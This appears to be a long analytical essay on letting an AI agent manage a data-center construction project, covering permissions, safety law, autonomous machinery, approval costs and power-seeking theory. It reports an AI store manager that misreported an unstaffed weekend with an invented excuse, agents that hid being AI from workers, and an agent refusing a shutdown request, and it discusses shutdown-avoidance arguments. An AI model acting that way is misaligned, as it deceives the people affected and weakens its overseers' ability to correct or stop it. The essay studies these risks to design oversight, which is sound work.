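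Another safeguard is to have a third party pay the bills. American lenders sometimes use a title company or a specialist firm, which checks the waivers and the progress on site before paying anyone. On some British public projects, the owner puts the money into a project bank account, held in trust, which pays the main contractor and its named subcontractors directly. The owner and contractor must both authorize the payments. An AI could prepare the payment list for either arrangement, but it couldn't add a new bank account and send money there on its own. These arrangements are less useful against inflated amounts, because if the AI has certified too much for the drain, the firm that did the work will still be overpaid from the account.

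### What today's construction software does

The 61 percent adoption figure that Samsami cites comes from AGC's *Dampened Expectations* (2026), produced with the software company Sage. That figure includes firms that only plan to increase their investment in AI, so it overstates current use. In the same report, 20 percent of firms use AI for design or preconstruction and 16 percent for recruitment, training or other personnel work. The largest category, office and administrative work, could include anything from tidying up emails to approving invoices.

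A survey of individual workers produced different results. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* that 43.5 percent of American construction workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 37.4 percent a year earlier. The estimate for the first quarter was 51.4 percent. Much of the drop between quarters may be sampling noise, since it seems unlikely that so many people stopped using AI within three months.

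Some vendors say their products already have powers like those of the AI that may instruct. In August, Field Materials (2026), which sells purchasing software to contractors, announced agents that can approve or flag invoices, send crews' orders to suppliers and reorder materials when stock runs low. The company says they "don't hallucinate and are deterministic". Deterministic software gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong. If it misreads a delivery ticket for 10 cubic yards of concrete as 100, it will misread that ticket the same way every time. The release gives no error rates, and the customer it quotes mostly describes what the agents could do for his company.

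The larger savings promised for AI are also estimates. MIT and Suffolk, a contractor with an interest in the result, claim in a joint study that six uses of AI together could cut project costs by 17 to 20 percent and schedules by 22 to 25 percent (Thibault, 2026, *Suffolk, MIT detail where AI can shave costs and schedules in construction*).

Independent evidence on contract questions is older and less encouraging. Samsami cites a 2024 study in which general-purpose models gave false answers to between 58 and 88 percent of direct questions about federal court cases. Commercial legal research tools did better because they retrieve relevant documents first, but they still gave false information on 17 to 33 percent of queries in a 2025 study. Newer models are probably more accurate. Finding a clause in a contract the AI has been given is also easier than recalling a randomly chosen court case.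 But construction contracts have their own difficulties, such as an amendment on page 400 that reverses a clause on page 30.

There is less evidence on schedules and drawings. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents in Construction* (Samsami, 2026) describes early tests on scheduling and general project tasks that produced useful results but also substantial and unpredictable errors. The review rates language-model agents "emerging" in contract management and design review, and does not rate them mature in any part of construction. It also cites research that found almost no use of language models for core engineering calculations such as structural loads, partly because they handle numbers unreliably.

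An owner can test the AI on finished projects instead of relying on published averages. The owner could take 200 questions that contractors asked on those projects, give the AI only the documents available at the time, and have an engineer compare its answers with what the builders eventually did. The test should include questions where the right response was to go and look, because an AI that always answers will do badly on those.

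### Two days of tested work and two years of building

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. By comparison, a human manager might spend 4,000 hours on a two-year project.

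The comparison may understate how well AI could do this job, because a construction project consists of many shorter tasks rather than one 4,000-hour task. An engineer might take an afternoon to answer the drain question and a day to check the quotation. Most tasks in this kind of supervision are well within the measured range.

However, METR's tasks mostly involve software and have clear criteria for success, and a 50 percent success rate is far too low for someone giving orders on a building site. Even an AI that answered 98 percent of questions correctly would get 30 wrong out of 1,500. People make mistakes too, but work based on a wrong answer may be covered with concrete and go unnoticed for months until an inspector finds it.

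The manager also has to remember in October what it decided in March. If the AI forgets that it moved the drain, it may approve a fence post on top of the new pipe. NEC4 already requires records to help human managers who change jobs or forget things, and these would help an AI too. The contractor issues a revised schedule, typically every month, and the Project Manager updates a register of known risks within a week of each meeting about them. An AI that reads both before each decision relies less on its own memory, provided that someone on site checks that the pipe is in the location recorded in the register.

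## Directing workers and machines on the site

Rerouting the drain means digging a new trench and carrying forty concrete pipes to it from the storage yard. An AI manager can ask the contractor's foreman to send a crew, or it can give the job to machines that drive themselves. On most sites today only the first is possible, but self-driving trucks, bulldozers and excavators already do some earthmoving.

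An AI that directs a crew depends on the workers agreeing to do the job. A laborer who smells gas in the trench can climb out, tell the foreman and refuse to go back. A driverless excavator carries out its control software's commands unless an operator or an interlock (a device that cuts the power when, for example, someone opens a gate) stops it. A fleet of driverless machines therefore adds more to the AI's own power than a crew that can move the same amount of earth. Mechanics and fuel drivers can also refuse to repair or refuel the machines, but that takes much longer to have an effect.

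### Who employs the crew

The drain crew normally works for the main contractor or a subcontractor, which pays the wages, carries the insurance and decides who to fire. An AI can't be the employer because it isn't a legal person. If the AI manager only tells the foreman what has to be finished by Thursday, the arrangement is much like any other project's. If it texts each laborer a list of tasks every morning and decides who comes back next week, a court might find that the owner is also an employer, because American courts look closely at who controls the work.

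Andon Labs, the startup behind the Stockholm café, tried a more direct arrangement in early 2026. It had bought equipment for a small gym on the roof and asked Bengt, its office AI agent, to get it assembled. According to Progkids, a coding school's blog, Bengt had unrestricted access to a bank account and could see the roof through a camera. Bengt tried Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs, and got eight rejections, but a worker arrived by the end of the week. Bengt phoned him with instructions, watched him through the camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left a good review.

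Bengt didn't tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching him. Andon Labs regards both omissions as mistakes. When the company called him afterwards, he said he had already guessed that Bengt was an AI because it sounded like a bot, and that he had no complaints.

So an AI with a phone and money can get physical work done without a robot. But one contented worker on a short job is little evidence that the arrangement is safe. If he had found a loose railing, he could have told Bengt, but there was no foreman to come up and look at it. The lack of a foreman matters more when the work is in a trench eight feet deep.

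AI agents can now also advertise for workers on a website called RentAHuman. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that the website had more than 11,000 job ads in February, including one for counting pigeons in Washington, and that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer. The platform claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), so many more people seem to want these jobs than get them. A construction AI could use RentAHuman to hire someone to photograph a delivery or check whether a road is open.

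People's ability to refuse a job gives less protection when the job is very small. Someone hired for 20 minutes to switch off a breaker in a shed can't know that it powers the site's emergency stops, though the contractor's own electrician probably would know. The contractor can reduce this risk by admitting only people who have had the site's safety briefing, whoever hired them.

### The store in San Francisco

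Luna, another of Andon Labs' agents, had a bigger job that included some building work. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop, gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna found contractors on Yelp, according to AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna*. It also designed a wall painting and hired painters to do it, as co-founder Lukas Petersson says in ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*. For the storefront, it picked a painter in Afghanistan. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* suggests that it did so because it got stuck near the top of an alphabetical list of locations.

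Luna also recruited the shop's staff. It interviewed applicants by phone, offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and didn't always say that it was an AI unless they asked. It reasoned that mentioning this in the job ad would put off good applicants. The two full-time workers now know that Luna is an AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections.

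That arrangement mattered when one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal warning, but had lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was right for the job. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and concluded that the most advanced ones would also have recommended dismissal, while weaker ones would have hesitated more.

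Accounts of Luna's independence differ. Petersson told Lichtenberg that his company's businesses have no human decision-makers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice on Andon Market's website, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. The Next Web disagrees, saying that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. The dismissal fits The Next Web's account better, though Luna does seem to have chosen stock and set prices.

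Luna had more trouble with schedules than with hiring. According to ABC7 New York, it once mistakenly left the store without staff for three days, then downplayed the error in messages. The founders explain in *Reality*, a Latent Space interview, that Luna had stopped using its scheduling tool and was keeping the schedule in its own notes. When someone asked why the store was closed at the weekend, Luna replied that the team needed a break, although the tool showed people due to work.

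This kind of mistake does more harm on a construction site. If four concrete trucks arrive but the crew doesn't, the concrete starts to harden in the trucks. A made-up explanation also makes the underlying fault harder to find. The foreman should keep the crew's schedule himself and let the AI propose changes to it.

### Who answers for safety

American safety law puts most of its duties on employers. The drain crew's employer must protect them from recognized hazards, and a trench five feet deep or more generally needs shoring or sloped sides. A "competent person", who can recognize the dangers and has the authority to correct them immediately, must inspect the trench every day and get people out if it might collapse. An AI can warn this person that it rained heavily overnight, but it can't do the inspection.

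The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can also cite a "controlling employer" for failing to take reasonable care about hazards that other firms created. A controlling employer is a firm with general supervisory authority over the site, which a main contractor usually has and a construction manager may have. An AI manager might have as much influence over the site, but OSHA can only cite an employer. If the project company has no employees of its own, OSHA may have to turn to the main contractor or the firm that runs the AI. An owner can prevent an argument about which firm is responsible by naming, in every contract, one firm that has people on the site and the power to stop anyone's work.

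Federal rules protect a worker who refuses a task because he reasonably believes he faces death or serious injury, if there is no time for an official inspection and he has, where possible, asked his employer to fix the problem. Crane operators have a broader right to refuse work over any safety concern until a qualified person resolves it.

An AI could undermine these rights without anyone intending it. If it gives the most shifts to the crews that finish the most tasks, a crew that refuses to enter an unsafe trench finishes fewer tasks and gets fewer shifts the following week. The employer may then have punished a lawful refusal. To avoid this, the foreman could mark the task as a safety stop, and the AI would have to leave it out when it ranks crews.

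In Britain, the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM) require the project's owner, called the client, to make suitable arrangements for running the project safely and to keep them under review. If the project has more than one contractor, the client must appoint a principal designer to coordinate safety during design and a principal contractor to plan, manage and monitor the building work. A client that fails to make these appointments must carry out their duties itself.

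CDM counts a business as a contractor if it manages or controls construction work, even if it does no building itself. A firm whose AI gives orders to crews might therefore have a contractor's safety duties. CDM also requires people working under someone else's control to report dangers to that person. If those reports go to an address the AI manages, the principal contractor should get a copy directly.

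Newer laws deal with software that manages people, but most weren't written for building sites. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. It would probably cover a marketplace such as RentAHuman more clearly than a contractor managing its own crews. California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people, but the governor vetoed it. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets employers make more decisions by software alone, but a worker can contest a significant decision and have a person review it.

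These laws focus on hiring, discipline and dismissal. An AI could comply with all of them and still send a crew to the wrong trench, so the older safety duties remain the more important protection on a site.

### From a drawing to a moving machine

Machines need far more exact instructions than people do. A foreman told to "dig the new drain" knows to stay clear of the gas main, but a driverless excavator will avoid it only if the main is in its data or its sensors can detect it. The instruction passes through several stages before the bucket moves, and each can fail in a different way.

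| Stage | Digging the new drain | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design model | A 3D file gives the trench's position, depth and slope | The file is last week's version, and the machine digs very accurately in the wrong place |
| Task plan | Dig from the low end in thin layers, and keep trucks off the edge | The plan starts before anyone has marked the gas main |
| Machine command | Control software moves the boom, arm and bucket | The bucket overshoots |
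| Sensor report | Satellite positioning and angle sensors locate the bucket, and cameras look for people | A loose sensor gives the wrong depth |
| Correction | The software orders another pass where the trench is too shallow | It trusts the loose sensor and digs too deep |
| Emergency stop | A button or radio signal halts the machine | The signal uses the same network as the commands, and the network is down |

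An AI manager can be useful in the first two stages and can read the sensor reports. It doesn't need to steer the bucket, because ordinary control software is better than a language model at making the many small adjustments needed each second. The emergency stop should work even when all the other stages have failed.

*Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates* (Xiao, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested most of this chain on a full-size crane. The crane lifted concrete blocks weighing 2.4 tonnes from its flatbed onto a retaining wall. A program trained by trial and error planned each lift as a series of points in space. Other software calculated how far each joint had to move to reach the next point, and a conventional controller moved the joints. After each point, ChatGPT 5 used a photograph and the position data to write a short progress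 report.

A lift took about four minutes. In about six of 35 lifts, the block ended up one to three centimeters out of place, which a worker can correct by hand. The measure of progress was cruder:

progress = 1 − (horizontal distance still to go ÷ horizontal distance at the start)

If progress is measured by horizontal distance, a block that started 12 meters from its place on the wall and has three meters to go is 75 percent done. A block hanging directly above its place counts as 100 percent done, even though it is still in the air. An AI manager that relied on this measure alone to call in the next crew would send people under a hanging load.

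The image software raised a warning when it detected a person, and ChatGPT could cancel the warning if it judged from the photograph that the person was far enough away. This prevents needless stops, but it lets a language model override a safety sensor, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how often ChatGPT judged wrongly. If the warning stood, the crane stopped two to three seconds after the person appeared in the work area, enough time to walk about three or four meters at a normal pace. Professional crane operators watched the lifts and could step in at any moment, so the crew's safety never depended on ChatGPT alone.

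### Trucks that follow a route

The most established self-driving machines do little planning. Mining companies have used driverless haul trucks since about 2008. Each truck follows a mapped road by satellite positioning and stops if something blocks the way. The companies make the operation safer by keeping people out of the area and tracking every other vehicle in it.

Driverless trucks can follow their routes correctly and still crash. In 2019, two collided on a road wet from heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, though nobody was hurt. A data center site is harder to navigate than a mine because the roads move every few weeks and plumbers walk across them. Driverless trucks would suit the early earthworks best, when the contractor can still fence off a large area.

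### Two dams and a few excavators

In *China's robot-built 3D-printed dam ready in 2 years*, Chen reported in 2022 that an AI would control unmanned excavators, trucks, bulldozers, pavers and rollers to build the 180-meter Yangqu dam on the Tibetan Plateau layer by layer, with no human workers. The dam was due to be finished in 2024. The report relied on a paper by scientists involved in the project, whose leader, Liu Tianyun, compared building a dam to 3D printing.

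*China is using AI and 3D printing to build a 590-foot-tall dam*, a news story that Tsinghua University reposted, describes the planned routine. Driverless trucks would bring the material, bulldozers and pavers would spread it, and rollers with sensors would press it down. The machines would then report the condition of the layer to the central AI. The story adds that people would still have to mine the material.

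The power station has since gone into operation, but that doesn't confirm the claim about workers. Yangqu is a rockfill dam with a concrete face, and a power station also needs tunnels, steelwork and turbines, which rollers can't build. Nobody appears to have published a record of how many machines ran without drivers, for how many hours, or how often people took over. The 2022 reports are evidence that engineers planned to automate the filling of the dam, but not that an AI built it or that anyone built it without workers.

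Kajima, a Japanese contractor, has made a smaller but much better documented claim. At the Naruse dam in northern Japan, its driverless trucks, bulldozers and rollers placed a mixture of cement, sand and gravel in layers. People planned the work and supervised the machines from a control room. Kajima has reported that three or four people could look after more than a dozen machines. Other workers prepared the material, maintained the equipment and did jobs that the machines couldn't.

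Kajima's system removed most of the drivers from one repetitive part of the job and kept people in charge of the plan. The number of supervisors has to grow with the fleet. Suppose each machine needs three minutes of attention twice an hour. Fourteen machines then need 84 minutes of supervision an hour, which two people can manage. Forty machines need 240 minutes, which would leave four people no time to spare. If an owner buys more machines without adding supervisors, the software will make more of the decisions.

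On ordinary building sites, progress has been most visible in excavators. Bedrock Robotics, an American startup working with the contractor Sundt, reported in late 2025 that its self-driving excavators had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth at a 130-acre factory site. People supervised the excavators and drove the trucks the excavators loaded. Researchers at ETH Zurich went further in one respect, with an excavator that scanned boulders, worked out where each would fit, and built a dry-stone retaining wall six meters high and 65 meters long.

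Both results are impressive, but each machine repeated one kind of task in an area prepared for it. If the excavator reached an uncharted brick drain full of water, it might detect that the ground had changed and stop, which would be the right response. Someone would still have to find out what the drain was and who should pay for moving it.

### Language models as planners

An AI manager could fill some of that gap by turning plain-English instructions into lists of machine tasks. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (Saha, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with GPT-4, a much older model than those now available. In one test, a robot had to build a nine-brick wall, carrying three bricks at a time and using a quarter of its battery for each unit of distance. GPT-4's plan sent it to collect more bricks without enough charge, so it arrived back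 at the wall with an empty battery. In the other test, the robot had to scan every part of a small grid, but the plan often left out a corner.

A second language model then checked each plan against a list of rules and repaired the plan. All three models that Saha and colleagues used as checkers produced valid plans, usually by adding one stop at the charger or one more scan. But Llama 4's repair had the robot reach the charger with exactly 0 percent charge left. This obeyed the rule that the charge could never fall below zero, but a real robot on muddy ground would probably have stopped before it got there. The person who writes the rules has to include a safety margin. Ordinary software can also check battery use more reliably than a second language model, because the check is simple arithmetic.

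Language models also have difficulty directing robots in real rooms. The founders of Andon Labs told Latent Space that robotics companies often let a language model make the high-level decisions while separate software moves the robot. Their benchmark, Butter-Bench, tests those decisions with a small robot that resembles a robot vacuum. For example, a robot sent to collect a cup fails if it drives off before anyone has put the cup on it. In the 2025 results, the best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, compared with 95 percent for people. Newer models may do considerably better.

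In another of the company's tests, models had to produce a floor plan from 20 photographs of an apartment. At the time of the interview, no model had done better than chance. That is a serious weakness for a construction manager, who constantly has to work out from photographs where things are. Until models improve, an AI manager should get the position of a trench from a survey and use photographs mainly to notice changes.

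### Permissions the AI can do without

To assign work, an AI manager needs to know the plan and where people and machines are, and be able to send out tasks. It needs very little control over safety equipment.

| Permission | Does the AI need it to assign work? | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Read drawings, schedules and machine positions | Yes | The AI and the site staff |
| Send tasks to a foreman or a machine's queue | Yes, within areas and hours that people have approved | The AI |
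| Stop a machine | No, but it is useful | The AI and everyone on the site |
| Restart a machine after an emergency stop | No | A person who has checked the area |
| Change speed, load or distance limits | No, though it can suggest changes | The contractor's safety manager and an equipment engineer |
| Switch off an interlock or emergency stop | No | A technician, with the machine out of service |
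| Hold the only administrator login | No | The contractor should always have its own |
| Hire or dismiss workers | No, though it can recommend | The employer |

The AI can safely have more power to stop machines than to start them, because an unnecessary stop delays work while a wrong restart can kill somebody. An AI could still disrupt the project with repeated stops, so a person needs to be able to check the area and restart the machine without the AI's permission.

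Safety limits need protection from the AI because they slow the work down. Suppose the crane stops whenever anyone comes within 20 meters, which delays work by an hour a day. An AI that aims to finish early has a reason to cut the limit to 10 meters. The shorter limit might be reasonable for light loads, but the safety manager should decide that after watching a few lifts. The safety manager should also decide whether to cancel a warning that someone is near the crane. If the warning keeps going off for people outside the fence, an engineer can redraw the zone instead of letting a language model judge each case.

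An emergency stop also shouldn't depend on the AI's agreement. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference in June, refused when a member of *Fortune*'s staff asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. The refusal may have been reasonable, since staff had been trying to trick Vendo all along and this person may have had no authority over it. But a laborer who sees a colleague under the crane shouldn't have to persuade the AI to stop it. The international standard for emergency stops requires that the stop override every other function and that releasing the button alone not restart the machine.

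Cutting a machine's power can be an unsafe way to stop it. A truck on a slope needs its brakes, and a crane that freezes leaves its load hanging over whatever is below. Engineers therefore have to define a safe stopping procedure for each machine in advance, and the AI shouldn't be able to edit it. Under the EU's new machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, software that keeps learning must not take a machine beyond its defined task and area of movement.

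The login is easier to overlook because it causes no trouble until the AI fails. The Next Web describes two doctors who tried to buy something at Andon Market in June while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop wasn't authorized to take cash or a card, and the doctors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna. On a construction site, the same fault could leave an excavator parked across the fire lane with nobody able to move it. The contractor should have its own administrator account for the machines and use it for a shift every month or so, since a password unused for a year may no longer work.

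## One data center under four divisions of control

An owner has to consider an AI's control over the land, orders, bills and machines together, because modest control over each could add up to a great deal of control over the whole project. Suppose building the data center on the 60 acres takes 500 working days, or about two years, and the owner is choosing among four arrangements. The AI could advise people who do everything themselves. It could do the work but wait for a person to approve each binding step. It could act alone within limits and ask about the rest. Or it could direct the project company, which would hold the land, the money and the machine credentials.

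### Who holds the land, the money and the logins

| | AI advises | AI waits for each approval | AI acts within limits | AI directs the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The director decides and signs | The AI drafts, and the director approves and signs | The AI drafts, and the director approves and signs | The AI decides, and the director signs what it sends |
| Permit filings | Staff write and file them | The AI files after the applicant approves | The AI files after the applicant approves | The AI decides what to file and when |
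| Supplier orders | The finance director places them | The AI places each one after she approves it | The AI buys complete installations costing up to $2 million, and she approves the rest | The AI places any order |
| Changes to the work | The Project Manager orders them | The AI sends each one after she approves it | The AI orders small changes, and she approves the largest | The AI orders any change |
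| Money | The finance department pays | The finance department pays | The finance department pays | The AI holds the bank login |
| Machines | The contractor assigns the tasks | The AI sends each task after the contractor approves it | The AI sends tasks for approved areas and hours | The AI holds the administrator login |
| Stopping the AI | People ignore its advice | People refuse the next step | The owner withdraws the AI's authority and tells the suppliers | The shareholders replace the director and recover the logins |

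In all four arrangements, a licensed engineer seals the drawings and the county decides on the permits, so giving the AI more control wouldn't save much time on those steps.

The owner gives up the most control when it moves from setting limits on the AI to letting it direct the company. Under limits, the finance department can still hold back a payment and the contractor can still park an excavator. If the AI holds the logins to the bank account and the machines, the shareholders must appoint a new director, persuade the bank to accept the director's signature and reset the machine passwords to stop it. The AI could keep spending and digging for days in the meantime.

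The extra control would sometimes benefit the owner. Suppose on day 180 the transformer's manufacturer writes that another customer has canceled, so the owner can have its transformer six weeks early for an extra $400,000 if it accepts by noon the next day. If only the transformer is holding up the opening, opening six weeks earlier is worth nearly $7 million.

An advising AI can recommend the deal within a minute, but someone has to write the reply, and the offer may lapse if the finance director is on a plane. An AI that waits for approval has the reply ready, so she only has to approve it on her phone. An AI with limits must ask her too, because the transformer as a whole costs more than $2 million. An AI that directs the company accepts immediately, but it would also accept if the email came from a fraudster with a new bank account, and nobody would have a chance to notice before it did.

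### How much time approvals would take

The cost of approvals depends on how many decisions the project needs. All the counts here are assumptions:

| Decision | Number in 500 working days | Number people review under limits |
|---|---|---|
| Permit filings | 25 | 25 |
| Packages of work or equipment | 60 | 60 |
| Change orders | 400 | The 60 largest |
| Payment claims | 240 | 240 |
| Contractors' questions | 3,000 | 0 |
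| Total | 3,725 | 385 |
| Average per working day | 7.45 | 0.77 |

The 240 payment claims would come from ten firms billing every month for two years. The number of questions, assumed to be 3,000, matters most and is the easiest to check. *Request for information frequency and their turnaround time in construction projects* analyzes 168 projects in Australia and New Zealand with 53,042 formal requests for information, an average of about 316 per project. The assumed number is nearly ten times that. But the same projects generated more than a million pieces of correspondence, about 6,150 each, and many questions never become formal requests. Large, complex projects also had significantly more requests per day and waited longer for answers. So 3,000 is plausible for a data center but probably high.

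One person could do the reviewing. At ten minutes each, 7.45 decisions take about an hour and a quarter a day. If the AI only advises, staff also have to write and send everything, which takes about five hours a day at 40 minutes per decision. Under limits, the reviewer could spend an hour on each of the 385 decisions and still average only 46 minutes a day. The same daily 46 minutes spread over all 3,725 decisions would give her about six minutes for each.

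Waiting for the reviewer costs far more than her time. A simple estimate is:

added delay = number of decisions × share that hold up the project × wait for each

Suppose 5 percent of decisions hold up the project, one after another.

| What people review | Decisions | Added working days if each waits two days | Added working days if each waits a quarter of a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,725 | 373 | 47 |
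| Everything, with only 316 questions | 1,041 | 104 | 13 |
| Filings, packages, payments and the 60 largest changes | 385 | 39 | 5 |

At $5 million a month, 373 working days cost the owner about $89 million, and 47 days cost about $11 million. So an owner who wants to approve everything should pay for reviewers who answer within two hours, because even a team costing $1 million a year would cost far less than the delay it prevents.

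These figures are probably too high, since delays on a real site often overlap. If the crew can lay cable while it waits for an answer about a door, the wait adds no delay. Projects with human managers also have waits, so supervising an AI doesn't account for all of the delay. The 5 percent is also a guess. At 1 percent, reviewing everything with a two-day wait adds about 75 days.

When the AI works faster under limits, nobody reviews 3,340 of its decisions beforehand. These are the 340 smaller changes and all the questions. If the AI gets 2 percent of them wrong, it makes about 67 mistakes. A consultant who rechecks 100 decisions at random should find about two of them, enough to show roughly how often the AI errs. Rare, serious mistakes are much harder to find this way. If only ten of the 3,340 decisions are dangerous, the consultant will miss all ten about 74 percent of the time. Random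 checks therefore can't replace firm limits on what the AI may do.

### Counting what the AI could bring about

The approval figures show how much work people do, but not how much power the AI has. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure that power.

An older measure is called empowerment. As *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, explains, it treats the link between an agent's actions and what the agent later observes as a communication channel, and asks how much information the channel can carry. Written in terms of the resulting situation, the formula is:

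empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here s is the present situation, A is the action, S′ is the situation that follows, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I is mutual information, the number of bits someone learns about the action by seeing the result. The formula uses the p(a) that makes this number largest. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same result.

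When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂(n), where n is the number of outcomes the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof. The agent's actions fully determine the outcome, so no information is lost to chance, and the channel from actions to outcomes carries the most information when the agent makes all n outcomes equally likely.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted a measure closer to the everyday meaning of power, the ability to achieve many different goals. They call it POWER:

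POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

The reward function R scores every situation and so represents one possible goal. V is the most reward a perfect planner with that goal could collect from s onward. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher γ gives more weight to the distant future. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit.

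Both measures are easy to calculate in a toy case. Suppose the AI can steer the project to any one of n final outcomes, where it then stays. Each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The best of the n values is below x only if all of them are, which has probability xⁿ. The average best value is therefore the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is n/(n + 1).

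| Outcomes the AI can reach | Example | Expected best value | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It can only carry out the owner's plan | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 4 | It can choose among four approved designs | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 99 | It directs the company | 0.99 | 6.63 bits |

Going from 4 outcomes to 99 more than triples empowerment but raises the expected best value by only 0.19, because no outcome can be worth more than 1 and the best of four is already close to that. The gain is much larger if each outcome instead has a 1 percent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless. The expected best value is then 0.01 with one outcome, 0.04 with four and 0.63 with 99. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the assumption about values, so an owner shouldn't rely much on the exact figure.

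The toy case also shows that a veto limits the AI mainly when the director uses it to rule out particular outcomes. Suppose the AI can propose 99 outcomes and the director may refuse any of them. If he would refuse 95, the AI can reach only four. If he signs whatever the AI sends, n is still 99, as it would be without a veto. If he rejects half of all proposals without reading them and the AI can ask again, it can still reach all 99 outcomes, though each takes two attempts on average.

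To calculate n, the owner has to predict how the director will behave. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) similarly averages over a robot's expected behavior before measuring how much a person can influence the world they share. For an AI manager the roles are reversed, and the calculation has to include the director's habits as well as his legal rights. Those habits may change during the project, because reviewers have reasons to stop using a veto.

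Even a director who reads everything has less choice than the AI. If he can only accept or refuse a proposal, his choice is 1 bit, while the AI chose that proposal from 99. If the AI has to offer three real alternatives, he can choose one or refuse all three, which gives him four options, or 2 bits.

Empowerment can also account for spending limits. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines a version that includes only the sequences of actions an agent's starting budget allows. If 95 of the 99 outcomes cost more than the AI's total budget, the AI has 2 bits of empowerment. The budget has to apply to the whole sequence, because otherwise the AI could reach the expensive outcomes by splitting purchases.

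Both measures can be misleading. An AI that may pick any of 1,000 paint colors has almost 10 bits of empowerment, while one that may choose among four owners for the finished building has only 2, though the choice of owner matters far more. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the same problem can arise for the people an AI is supposed to serve, because a person could have unlimited influence over things irrelevant to every goal they might hold. A dashboard with 1,000 settings could therefore score very well without giving the owner any useful control.

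POWER has a different weakness, because it assumes a perfect planner. A perfect planner would guess the password to the company's bank account on the first try, so POWER counts the money as within reach of any AI with a keyboard. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a winning lottery ticket, and offer a version that counts only what the agent knows how to do. In one of their examples, with evenly spread values, an agent that knows how to reach three of five final outcomes scores 3/4, and its score rises to 5/6 once it learns how to reach the other two. Similarly, an AI manager could gain power by reading an email that contains a password, without being given a new permission.

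### What the power theorems leave open

An AI that could reach 99 outcomes might still do exactly what the owner wants. Turner and colleagues proved several theorems about when an ideal planner would seek power. Roughly, if one choice keeps open a copy of everything that another choice keeps open, plus something more, the larger choice is best for most goals. "Most" here means that when the same rewards are shuffled among the outcomes, more of the shuffles favor the larger choice.

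On the day of handover, the owner wants to switch the AI manager off. Being switched off is one of 100 possible outcomes, and the other 99 require the AI to stay on. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one the AI values most, staying on is better in 99 percent of cases.

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for ideal planners in simplified worlds, and they say real AI systems rarely plan perfectly. They also show that more power isn't always worth having. In one of their examples, a detour leaves three final outcomes open and the direct route leaves two, so the detour has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice only one time in three. Similarly, a third crane supplier would give a builder more choice, but the builder doesn't need it if one of its current two is good enough.

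Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes five objections to using such theorems as evidence that AI threatens humanity:

- Premise shifting. The theorems are about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, while the warnings they support are about AIs permanently disempowering humanity.
- The wise fool. The models treat an AI as clever enough to overpower everyone but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so.
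- Designer neutrality. Shuffling the rewards ignores the people who chose them, who were presumably trying to choose well.
- Threat durability. Some of the dangers would have easy technical fixes.
- Amorality. The AIs in the models have little or no moral understanding or motivation, so the results don't carry over to an AI that has some.

He illustrates the problem of easy fixes with Dreamland, where the designers replace the single "off" outcome with a large network of harmless ones, such as different ways of counting sheep. An AI that enters can't leave. Suppose the owner retires its AI manager to an archive with 1,000 such outcomes. By the same counting as before, retirement is now best in 1,000 of 1,099 cases, or 91 percent. If the argument is sound, the owner can easily make its AI retire willingly. But if the AI would see that all the sheep-counting is alike, then counting outcomes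 was a poor way to predict its behavior.

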